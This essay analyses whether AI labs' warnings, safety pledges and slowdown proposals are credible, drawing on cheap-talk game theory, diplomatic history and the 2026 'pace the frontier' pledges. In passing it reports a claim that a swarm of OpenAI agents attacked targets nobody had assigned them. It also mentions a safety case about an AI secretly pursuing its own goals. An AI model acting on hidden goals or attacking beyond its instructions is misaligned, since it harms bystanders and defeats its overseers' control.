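The early-warning paper also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe. The lab can do this without lying, because every result it discloses may be genuine.

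Suppose a test produces an alarming result 50% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it's safe. A rival initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the rival knows that the lab ran one test and would have reported the result either way, an alarming result raises its belief that the model is dangerous to 83%. Now suppose the rival knows that the lab ran 20 tests and would publish only an alarming result. A safe model would produce at least one alarming result 88% of the time, so the published result raises the rival's belief to only 53%.

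This hurts the lab if the model really is dangerous. About half of its 20 tests would have given alarming results, and a complete report would have left the rival almost certain of the danger. But once the rival suspects the lab of choosing which results to report, the lab can't regain its trust just by saying that this time it has reported everything.

Evidence is much more informative when the listener knows what the speaker could have shown. Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, considers a speaker that can prove that the danger reaches its true level, but not that it exceeds it. A speaker that has found the worst possible danger will prove it. The listener then knows that anyone who offers less proof has found something less serious, so a speaker with the next-worst finding wants to prove that too. The same reasoning applies down the scale, so every speaker reveals exactly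 what it found, even if all of them want the listener to be as cautious as possible. A working demonstration of a dangerous ability comes close to this kind of proof, but a hand-picked transcript doesn't if nobody knows how many others the lab threw away.

Common reporting rules could make warnings more credible. The early-warning paper assesses how well current warning systems resist strategic manipulation and offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that addresses the risk of an AI secretly pursuing its own goals. If labs agreed on such a procedure before testing, they would have less room to choose the most frightening results afterward.

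### Does it help if the listener can check?

According to the early-warning paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A rival with a nearly equal model can soon repeat the test, so a lab that exaggerates may gain only a few weeks and could lose the rival's trust. A lab that is far ahead is harder to believe, because it may be the first to see a new danger and its competitors have no comparable model to test for it.

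However, a listener's own information can also make exaggeration safer for the speaker. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives an example in which the danger is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the speaker wants the level of caution to exceed the danger by 1/3. The speaker can credibly tell a listener with no other information whether the danger is 0 or one of the two higher values. When the danger is 0, the speaker wants caution of 1/3, but a false alarm would lead to caution of 3/4, which is further from 1/3 than 0 is.

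The listener then gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A speaker that raises a false alarm now expects the signal to move the listener's choice back toward the truth. The listener will probably choose 1/2, and otherwise 0.65, both of which are closer to 1/3 than 0 is. The speaker therefore lies when the danger is 0, and the listener can no longer learn anything from its warnings. The signal leaves the listener worse off, raising its average loss from 0.042 to 0.071.

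Moreno de Barreda proves that, for any given bias, all communication ends if the listener's own signal is precise enough. This is compatible with the early-warning result, which concerns a different kind of checking. In Moreno de Barreda's model, the listener uses its signal as a substitute for the speaker's information, and the speaker faces no penalty if the two disagree. She points to earlier work by the economist Wojciech Olszewski, in which the speaker wants to seem honest and stays truthful because the listener can cross-check its statements. An AI developer might therefore exaggerate the danger more when a rival has a rough private estimate of it, but should exaggerate less when the rival can rerun the developer's own test.

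Hearing from several competitors may help less than one would expect. Moreno de Barreda describes a result by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that when a decision maker consults two experts in turn and both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker can't do better than to ignore the more biased one. Two labs that both want a third to slow down resemble these experts. But the experts in such models know the truth exactly, while real labs run different, imperfect tests, so a second lab's results could still correct the first lab's mistakes.

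### What warnings reveal about who is ahead

A lab that reports alarming results from its next model also reveals to its rivals that it has such a model. The rivals may respond more to that news than to the warning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that information about rivals' capabilities can calm a race or make it more dangerous.

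Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a risky technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each starts with some level of capability and can sacrifice performance to make its version safer. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the winner's technology then either works or causes a disaster that harms both states. They compare a race in which both capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own.

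Public information makes states safer if it reveals that one is far ahead, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. If it reveals that they are close, both cut corners on safety. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In one set of calculations, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below that.

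The effect is easiest to see when decisiveness is so extreme that the slightest lead guarantees victory. The leader's probability of avoiding disaster is then its lead in capability divided by enmity (how bad it is to lose, on a scale from 0 to 1), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a publicly known lead of 0.09 gives the leader a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. A lead of 0.45 raises this to 50%, and a lead of 0.9 raises it to 100%.

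A leader with a narrow lead would like its rival to think the lead is wide. If the rival believed this and stopped cutting corners, the leader could be more careful and still win. Leaders with narrow leads and leaders with wide ones therefore both have reason to say "we are far ahead," so the statement on its own shouldn't convince anyone. A laggard close behind has the opposite motive and may prefer to keep its progress secret.

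Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the risks of boasting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The Soviets hoped the United States would give up the race and accept their foreign policy demands, but it built missiles faster. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

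They suggest that the buildup might not have happened if the Soviets had backed up their claims. The case fits their model imperfectly, though. In the model, a state that knows it is far behind competes less, but the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead and the buildup happened anyway. A rival that thinks it can still catch up may respond to a boast by speeding up.

Demonstrations can have the same effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was ahead, but the United States was close behind and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons secretly from the 1970s and avoided setting off a race with its rivals. An AI lab's most convincing warning to its competitors may be a demonstration of what its model can do, but that could also persuade them that the next step is within reach.

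*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favored sharing general findings widely and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies. Rivals who heard a warning without seeing the evidence would then have to trust the technical body's judgment, which may be easier than trusting a competitor's. The participants also suggested legal protection for developers that disclose a risk before they have a way to reduce it. Without it, developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they find, so a rival shouldn't take a lab's silence as evidence that its tests found nothing.

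## Does the need to be believed again keep rivals truthful?

In most of the models so far, rivals talk only once, so a liar never has to deal with its listener again. AI developers and governments, however, deal with one another for years. A rival that catches a developer lying may ignore the developer's next pledge or warning, which gives the developer a reason to tell the truth even though talk is still costless. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) lists concern for reputation among five standard explanations of why people listen to someone who is plainly trying to influence them.

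### What is a good name worth?

Suppose a developer gains 10 once by lying, while being believed by its rival is worth 2 to it in every later period. If the rival catches the lie, it never believes the developer again. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Being believed in all later periods is then worth 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2δ/(1 − δ). The developer does at least as well by being honest if this is at least 10, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. When δ is 0.95, being believed is worth 38, nearly four times the gain from lying.

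The rival doesn't have to disbelieve the liar forever. With δ at 0.95, the liar loses slightly more than 10 from six periods of disbelief. A temporary penalty is more plausible because a rival that benefits from talking would find it hard to ignore the liar for good.

Repetition can also lead a developer to keep a pledge that it would break in a single encounter. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives each developer 7, racing alone gives the racer 8 and mutual racing gives each 6. A developer that breaks its pledge gains 1 at once but loses 1 in every later period if its rival responds by racing from then on. It therefore keeps the pledge if δ is at least 1/2. Rivals could sustain restraint this way without communicating, so a pledge helps mainly by making clear what conduct to expect and what would count as a breach.

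### Why a good record can mislead

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. In his model, only actions can show reliability, and a speaker becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. But an enemy also has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. Sobel's theory describes when the enemy benefits from exploiting the reputation this builds.

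Suppose a rival thinks a company is equally likely to be cautious or a committed racer. The company promises to publish a safety report by a certain date, and does so. If every racer would have kept such an easy promise, the rival's belief that the company is cautious stays at 50%. If half of all racers would have broken it, the belief rises to 67%. A kept promise is therefore good evidence of caution only if a racer would have been tempted to break it, and a long record of keeping easy promises may be little help in predicting whether the company will keep its first hard one.

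A speaker may also care about seeming competent, but this doesn't always make it more truthful. According to Little, such a speaker may tell listeners what they already believe, or make stronger claims than its information supports. A lab that wants its competitors' respect might hesitate to report a danger they consider far-fetched.

### What happens when the race has a finish?

A developer's reputation is valuable in the next period only if the race is still going on. If the race has a probability h of ending for good in each period, the developer's effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). With δ at 0.95, that factor stays above 5/6 only if h is below about 12%.

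| Chance that the race ends in each period | Value of being believed later | Does a lie that gains 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | No |
| 5% | 18.5 | No |
| 10% | 11.8 | No |
| 20% | 6.3 | Yes |
| 30% | 4.0 | Yes |

At the 12% threshold, the race lasts about eight periods on average. The incentive to be honest depends on how many more times the developer will need its rival to believe it, which can differ from the number of years left. Suppose two developers expect the race to last three years. If they deal with each other once a year, the chance of the race ending is about one in three per period, and a developer gains by lying. If they deal with each other every quarter, the chance is about one in twelve, and being believed is worth 13.5, assuming the other numbers stay the same. Frequent dealings over moderately important matters can therefore support honesty even in a fairly short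 race.

But a decisive finish also makes some lies far more valuable. If fooling a rival once more could settle the race, the liar gains a share of the whole prize instead of just 10. With δ at 0.95, any lie that gains more than 38 is worth telling even in a race that never ends.

A known end date would weaken reputation even further. In the last period, nobody has a reputation left to protect, so the listener ignores what it is told. A reputation for honesty is therefore worth nothing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, reexamined a game with this property and found that a small amount of doubt about the players' payoffs was enough to make reputation matter again. If a rival thinks a developer might be sincere, even an insincere developer may want to preserve that impression for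 a time, though it still has a strong incentive to exploit the rival's trust near the end.

A developer that predicts a decisive breakthrough within a few years gives its rivals a reason to trust it less, because if it believes its forecast, it expects to need their trust only a few more times. The problem is smaller if AI progress has no decisive endpoint and the leading companies go on competing for decades.

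### Lies that nobody catches

Reputation can punish a lie only if the rival detects it. If the rival detects a lie with probability q, a liar with δ = 0.95 expects to lose 38q in a race that never ends, so a developer will stay honest only if q is at least 26%. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in each period, q must be at least about 85%. Slow detection also weakens the penalty, because a developer can keep lying until its rival finds out.

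This makes some statements much more trustworthy than others. A rival will soon know whether a company delayed a release as promised, but it may never learn what an unreleased model could do or how much computing power went to safety research. A chief executive who claims to be afraid puts very little reputation at stake, because a rival can hardly catch a lie about a feeling.

*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) models a speaker who faces a series of short-lived listeners, with a sometimes wrong signal after each period about what the speaker had known. Concern for future credibility can serve the speaker as well as a binding commitment would, but only if the strategy it would want to commit to is honest. This suggests that a developer could build a reputation for telling the truth more easily than one for exaggerating only within limits.

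### Fearon's objection

Diplomats have faced these problems for much longer than AI developers. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should leave both better off. In one example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from war and won't settle for less. They can't both be right, so if they compared what they know about their strength, they should be able to find a deal that both prefer to war.

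Fearon argues that states also want the best possible deal, so they have reasons to misrepresent themselves. To win concessions, they may exaggerate their strength or resolve. They may also hide their strength to preserve the chance of a successful first strike, or hide their willingness to fight so they don't look like the aggressor. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The answers could have prevented a disastrous miscalculation, but only if Germany could have believed them.

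In his model, one state decides how much to demand from another, which then either accepts the loss or fights. Before the demand, the second state can announce which interests it would fight for. If the announcement is free, then at least in equilibria where the first state doesn't choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as without talk. As in Baliga and Morris's theorem, every type of speaker would choose the same announcement, here the one that led to the smallest demand.

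The two states in Fearon's model meet only once. In work published in 2002 and 2005, the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that states in continuing relationships hesitate to bluff because they may need others to believe them later. Reviewing a book on diplomacy in *ISSF Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), Sartori explains that claims of resolve carry information only if states that lack resolve are usually willing to admit it. An honest state may therefore have to give way on a minor issue to stay credible on a major one. The incentives to mislead that Fearon describes are likely to be strongest on the major issue, where a state could also gain most by sacrificing its reputation.

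Scholars disagree about how much reputations matter. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that states' past actions were closely connected to whether others later started disputes with them, even in different circumstances. But that is a reputation for standing firm, which a state can have without being known for honesty.

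### When does a private threat inform?

Costless statements can also carry information because of how the listener might respond. In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that this reply changed Russia's expectations, although it was costless and too noncommittal to put much of Germany's reputation at risk.

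Trager's explanation is that Germany took a risk by sending the reply. A state that receives a threat can give in or stand firm, but it can also build weapons, find new allies or strike first. Germany knew that even a veiled threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France, and Russia knew that Germany knew this. The reply was therefore evidence that Germany cared a great deal about Austria-Hungary.

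Suppose a threat has a 40% chance of winning a concession and a 60% chance of provoking a hostile alliance, which would be a loss of 8 for the threatening state. The threat is worth making only if the state values the concession at more than 12. States that value it less keep quiet, so a threat is informative even though making it uses no resources.

In the same model, silence can be misleading. A highly determined state may hide its determination, because revealing it would give its opponent time to prepare. If this carries over to AI, a developer that says nothing about its plans may be one of those most committed to racing.

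Trager's 2017 book *Diplomacy*, the subject of the roundtable, describes other ways that private statements can convey information. A large demand can show resolve because it risks leaving the speaker with no deal. In 1859, Austria refused a compromise under which it and Piedmont-Sardinia would both pull back their forces, and others inferred that it was willing to fight. A promise to defend a smaller ally can be credible because it might embolden the ally to start a war. A state that offers an ally better terms reveals that it expects trouble with someone else, and the ally can exploit this.

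### What the archives show

To test his theories, Trager collected the conclusions that British officials drew about other European powers between 1855 and July 1914, using documents the Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet and the monarch. He also collected demands, offers and assurances that those powers made from 1900 onward. The officials drew a much larger share of their conclusions from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons programs. Threats from weaker opponents also seemed to carry more information, which Trager's theory predicts because a weaker state risks more by making a threat.

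Sartori praises the data but points out that officials write to persuade colleagues and impress superiors, and don't always know why they reached a conclusion. Foreign Office staff also had more reason to write about diplomacy than about weapons. Another reviewer, Todd Hall, notes that the European diplomats of that era had learned to follow shared, well-understood rules. AI companies and the governments that deal with them have had much less time to develop such rules.

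Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, measured the effect of private statements, public statements and actions during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They gathered 3,977 State Department documents recording private Soviet statements, 10,715 public broadcasts and press releases, and 3,726 White House documents. They coded about 1,900 passages by hand for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also counted 91 hostile actions from newspaper reports, most of which involved stopping or detaining military convoys.

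The table gives their estimates of how much one more signal raised the number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve. The percentages are relative to the weekly average of about 2.5 documents, and the statements are by senior Soviet officials.

| Soviet signal | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
|---|---|---|
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |
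| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |

A private threat from a senior official had roughly half the effect of an action, while the effect of a public one wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. This goes against the common view that public statements are more credible because leaders lose support at home if they back down. Katagiri and Min think public statements are less informative because they address several audiences at once. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that the alert was meant to distract Americans from Watergate.

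A chief executive's public essay on AI risk has the same problem, since it also reaches regulators, investors and employees. A private conversation with a rival would at least make clear whom the message was for.

The study counts documents that express concern, so it doesn't measure how strongly officials believed a threat. It also assumes that a rise in concern soon after a signal was a response to that signal. It doesn't test whether the private statements were true.

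The crisis also suggests that one empty threat needn't destroy a speaker's credibility. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, but he had withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May. When he issued another in June 1961, American planners seriously discussed using nuclear weapons. The penalty in the worked example, where a rival never believes a liar again, may therefore be too harsh. However, the second ultimatum faced a new president, since Kennedy had taken office that January, and Khrushchev's earlier retreat didn't prove that he had been lying.

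### From threats to promises of restraint

Most of this evidence is about whether a state will fight, while AI pledges are about whether a developer or government will hold back. In Trager's explanation, a believed threat may lead its target to arm, and fear of this keeps less determined states from bluffing. But a committed racer wants its rival to relax, and a believed promise of restraint has that effect. The risk of leading a rival to arm, which makes private threats informative, therefore gives a racer no reason to avoid a false promise.

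Reassurance can fail even when a leader makes sacrifices to offer it. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, visited Israel in 1977, and as a result he lost his foreign minister and Egypt lost its membership in the Arab League. Marcus Holmes, another of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that Israeli defense officials still worried that the visit was a trick and that Israel's leader, Menachem Begin, remained unconvinced of Sadat's peaceful intentions.

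*Demonstrating Restraint* examines a particularly hard case, in which the United States tries to assure its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. Reputation would normally help, because other countries are less willing to cooperate with one that has broken its word. But a country with such an advantage might no longer care whether others cooperate, and its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Breaking the promise would still mean giving up the chance to prosper without ruling over others by force, but the paper argues that this probably wouldn't be enough to deter it.

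The speaker's intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or the prospect of dominance alters what the current ones want. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that a government sincerely intends restraint, and thinks a sincere government has a 10% chance each year of turning aggressive for good. After four years, the rival is only 59% sure that the government is still sincere. A reputation for honesty doesn't solve this problem, because the original promise may have been truthful. Regular talks can help by giving the rival fresh evidence, although *Demonstrating Restraint* treats diplomacy as a complement to costlier measures.

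Reassuring the adversary is easier if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to gain one. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would misuse it. The overall chance of misuse is 24%. If years of consistent diplomacy reduced the last figure to 60%, the overall chance would fall to 18%, which could be enough to dissuade an adversary that would attack only if it was above 20%. The adversary might also expect the advantage to be temporary. The United States would then need others to trust it again once the advantage ended, so it would still have a reason to protect its reputation.

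## When is a profession of caution pure strategy?

A committed racer that wants its rival to relax will say what a cautious developer would say. Baliga and Sjöström call this an insincere dovish strategy. Their example is the 1935 naval accord, in which Nazi Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British found Hitler's true strength hard to assess but thought trusting him was worth the risk. In 1940, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was better armed than they were. By contrast, Baliga and Sjöström think the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed a test ban treaty in 1963.

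These agreements sounded equally peaceful, so the speaker's incentives are a better way to tell them apart. Those incentives depend partly on who else is listening.

### How a second listener changes the message

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and makes a costless statement to two listeners. Each listener then chooses an action, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each action.

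In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer knows whether it is cautious or racing. The table shows what it gains by telling the truth instead of passing for the other type. A negative number means it would rather lie.

| Who hears the statement | Cautious developer's gain from honesty | Racer's gain from honesty | Can listeners believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival alone | 3 | −2 | No |
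| Investors alone | −1 | 3 | No |
| Rival and investors | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival, investors and regulators | 4 | −1 | No |

A racer would claim to be cautious if only its rival were listening, and a cautious developer would claim to be racing if only investors who want fast growth were listening. But if both audiences hear the same statement, a racer that claims caution gains 2 from its rival and loses 3 from its investors, so it admits that it is racing. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each audience keeps the speaker honest with the other.

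The last row adds regulators, who go easier on a company they think is cautious. Their leniency is worth 2 to either type, so a racer now gains 4 by claiming caution and still loses only 3. Every developer then claims to be cautious, and listeners learn nothing from the claim. Farrell and Gibbons, whose model has only two listeners, use the term "subversion" for this kind of damage.

Their example is close to the position of an AI company. A firm's claims reach both a competitor thinking of entering its market and the investors it needs for capital. If the firm could speak to the competitor alone, it would always try to discourage entry. If it cares more about raising capital than about keeping the competitor out, the investors' presence makes its public claims credible to the competitor too. If it cares more about keeping the competitor out, the investors can't believe it either.

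In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private is also honest in public. This isn't true in general. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean 2008) gives the speaker three possible types and finds cases in which the speaker can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. Farrell and Gibbons also suggest that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, posturing might replace real content. That would fit the finding that private Soviet threats over Berlin worried American officials more than public ones did.

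In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in the laboratory. Speakers conveyed more information when the theory allowed an honest equilibrium than when it allowed only a babbling one, and adding a second audience changed what they communicated.

### Who listens to an AI company?

A chief executive's essay on AI risk reaches rivals, regulators, recruits, customers and investors at once. Rivals, regulators and recruits probably reward a company for seeming cautious. So the essay can distinguish cautious companies from racers only if customers and investors would penalize a racer for claiming caution.

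Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges unsettled some of the companies' customers, although their effect on the planned share offerings was unclear. Investors in Anthropic have less power than usual to object, because its seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors who dislike caution can still pay less for the shares.

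The same company may also emphasize different things to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads it as saying that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that this kind of self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all."

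The two documents differ more in emphasis than in substance, since the essay also said that a general slowdown would require coordination. A coordination type would tell its investors, "We will race unless everyone slows down," but a committed racer could say the same if it expected the others never to agree.

Securities law penalizes materially false statements, so a share filing isn't pure cheap talk. But the law also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, to protect themselves from lawsuits. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, which include "existential risks to humanity." One warning among so many is only weak evidence of how afraid the company is.

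A speaker with several audiences may do best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. If neither employee knows, both may stay in hope, but an honest announcement would drive one away. An AI company could face the same problem if investors will fund it only when they are at least 40% sure it will race, and safety researchers will join only when they are at least 40% sure it is cautious. If both groups think it is equally likely to race or be cautious, the company gets the money and the researchers, but it would lose one or the other by making any clear statement.

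Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting progress, which "will still seem fast." That may accurately describe a middle course, but it is also wording that both groups can accept.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Critics accuse AI companies of professing fear to win favorable regulation, hold back competitors or advertise their products. David Sacks, for example, suspects regulatory capture. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. He writes that slowing the frontier sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat," meaning it protects the companies already in front. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

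Amodei's writing supports part of the charge. He says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." If every company slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead, which is better for them than for a challenger.

A reputation for caution also has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, and it may well work. But the commercial value of caution would also give a company that doesn't fear AI a reason to say it does.

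The timing is suspicious too, although it fits more than one explanation. Anthropic called for a slowdown about six weeks before its share filing, in a quarter when, according to Mowshowitz, it struggled relative to OpenAI and others. A company that is losing ground gains from a pause whether or not it fears a catastrophe. But Amodei explains the timing differently, saying that AI progress had sped up since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack.

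The companies' main reply is that their warnings have hurt them. Amodei says that Anthropic has kept warning about AI and supporting regulation even though this has led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He also says it has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports one such sacrifice, which the company disclosed in its prospectus. The delay was a real setback, but better protection against theft also guards Anthropic's most valuable property, so a racer might have accepted the same delay.

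The resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon seems to be better evidence that the fear is real. Coxon left days before the September essay, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" they could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Trent treats this as part of the marketing. But a researcher who resigns gives up a job and gains little if the company benefits, so the simpler explanation is that some of the company's staff are frightened. Their fear still doesn't show what the company would do if a rival held back.

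President Trump dismisses efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy," but he also asks why the companies would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." If the rules would do that, the companies can't be seeking them for profit. The charge that companies seek regulation for profit is more plausible for rules that cost a large company little and a small one a great deal.

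Amodei's November proposals for legislation include audits and speed limits. Audits have fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily, so they fit the charge of pure strategy fairly well. A speed limit at the frontier would slow the leaders first and give those behind time to catch up, so it fits less well, unless it is too loose to slow anyone.

The critics' argument that a company gains from professing fear is a good reason to ignore the profession, but a poor reason to conclude that the company is lying. If racers and cautious companies are equally likely to make the pledge, the pledge shouldn't change a rival's belief about which kind of company made it. The rival should trust the company less only if racers are more likely to pledge than cautious companies are.

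### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

Farrell and Rabin's price-fixing example, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," has the same structure as a pledge to slow down. They read the offer as a proposal that each firm produce half of what a monopolist would until one cheats, after which both go back to ordinary competition.

To put invented numbers on this, let the price be 12 minus the two firms' total output, and let production cost nothing.

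| What the two firms do | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compete, making 4 units each | 4 | 16 |
| Cut output to 3 units each | 6 | 18 |
| One keeps to 3 units, the other cheats and makes 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 for the honest firm, 20.25 for the cheat |

A firm that cheats gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later period. If it values the next period at more than about 53% of the present one, it does better by keeping to the deal, so the offer is self-committing. The offer still isn't self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also benefits if the other firm accepts, earning 20.25 instead of 16 for one period.

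The customers, who have no part in the conversation, pay 6 instead of 4. An AI slowdown could similarly hurt subscribers by giving them weaker models for the same money. Unlike a cartel, it could also protect them and everyone else from a catastrophe. We can't tell from the companies' profits alone which effect is larger, because an agreement could raise profits whether it mainly reduced competition or mainly reduced danger.

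Four subscribers to AI services made the collusion argument in court on September 18, within a week of the endorsements. They sued the four companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of September 12, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged violation as "publicly agreeing" to pace the frontier. There were no reports of a ruling by early December 2026.

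The companies need their statements to sound like commitments that depend on what the others do if they are to reassure one another, but they may prefer to describe the same statements as separate opinions when defending themselves against the suit. The legal risk therefore gives even a sincere company a reason to be vague. It also means that the pledges weren't entirely costless, but this doesn't make them good signals. A cost separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if it falls more heavily on the insincere, and a subscriber can sue either kind.

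Amodei had anticipated the problem. He asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for an exemption.

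Hawley's worry is reasonable, since a conversation about how fast to train the next model is hard to separate from one about how fast to compete. But without private talks, rivals have to rely on public statements written with regulators, customers and plaintiffs in mind, and they lose the benefit of free conversation, which almost ended the arms race in the Birmingham experiment. A waiver that let officials attend or read a transcript might preserve some of that benefit while making price-fixing riskier for the companies. However, having officials as an audience could change what the companies were willing to say.

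The disagreement between Amodei and Altman also matters to a listener. A company that says it will coordinate once it has a waiver can put off coordinating indefinitely if Congress never grants one. Altman gave up that excuse, at least for the work of building confidence in safety. Doing so required no sacrifice, so it isn't strong evidence of sincerity, but it makes later inaction harder to explain.

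### How a third party can provoke a race

So far, the speaker has wanted its rival to hold back. A third party may instead want to start a race, and costless talk can help it do so. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add a "provocateur" to a game much like their arms race. Everyone knows that the provocateur wants country A to be aggressive and country B to hold back. It knows how A's leader feels about conflict, and it can only make a public statement.

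In a stag hunt, both countries respond to such a speaker. The provocateur speaks up only when A's leader is a "weak moderate," who would normally hold back but would race if frightened enough. When B hears the provocation, it realizes that A is likely to be frightened into racing, so it races too. A expects B to do this, so A's fear is justified.

For example, suppose A's payoff from holding back is −50 if B races and 0 if B also holds back, while its payoff from racing is −30 if B races and −20 if B holds back. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will race, it expects −20 from holding back and −24 from racing, so it holds back. If a provocation raises that chance to 80%, A expects −40 from holding back and −28 from racing, so it races.

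Even a committed racer in A would be better off without the provocateur. With a racing cost of only 5, it would expect to gain 1 before the provocation and lose 3 after it, because it still prefers B to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the provocateur's presence hurts every type of leader in both countries, even when the provocateur says nothing. B infers from the silence that A isn't a weak moderate, and becomes more suspicious because weak moderates would have held back.

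Two countries could both gain by ignoring a provocation together, but neither gains by ignoring it alone. They may not trust each other to ignore it, and a leader who lets a provocation pass may look weak. Baliga and Sjöström's examples of provocations include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada, and an attack on India's parliament in 2001 by militants with ties to Pakistani intelligence.

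Claims that China will never slow down its AI development could work this way if Chinese officials heard them as a sign that the United States was about to speed up. American officials might then see China's reaction as proof that the claims had been right. An American company that wants lighter regulation, or an official who wants a larger budget, would have a motive to make such claims even if they weren't true.

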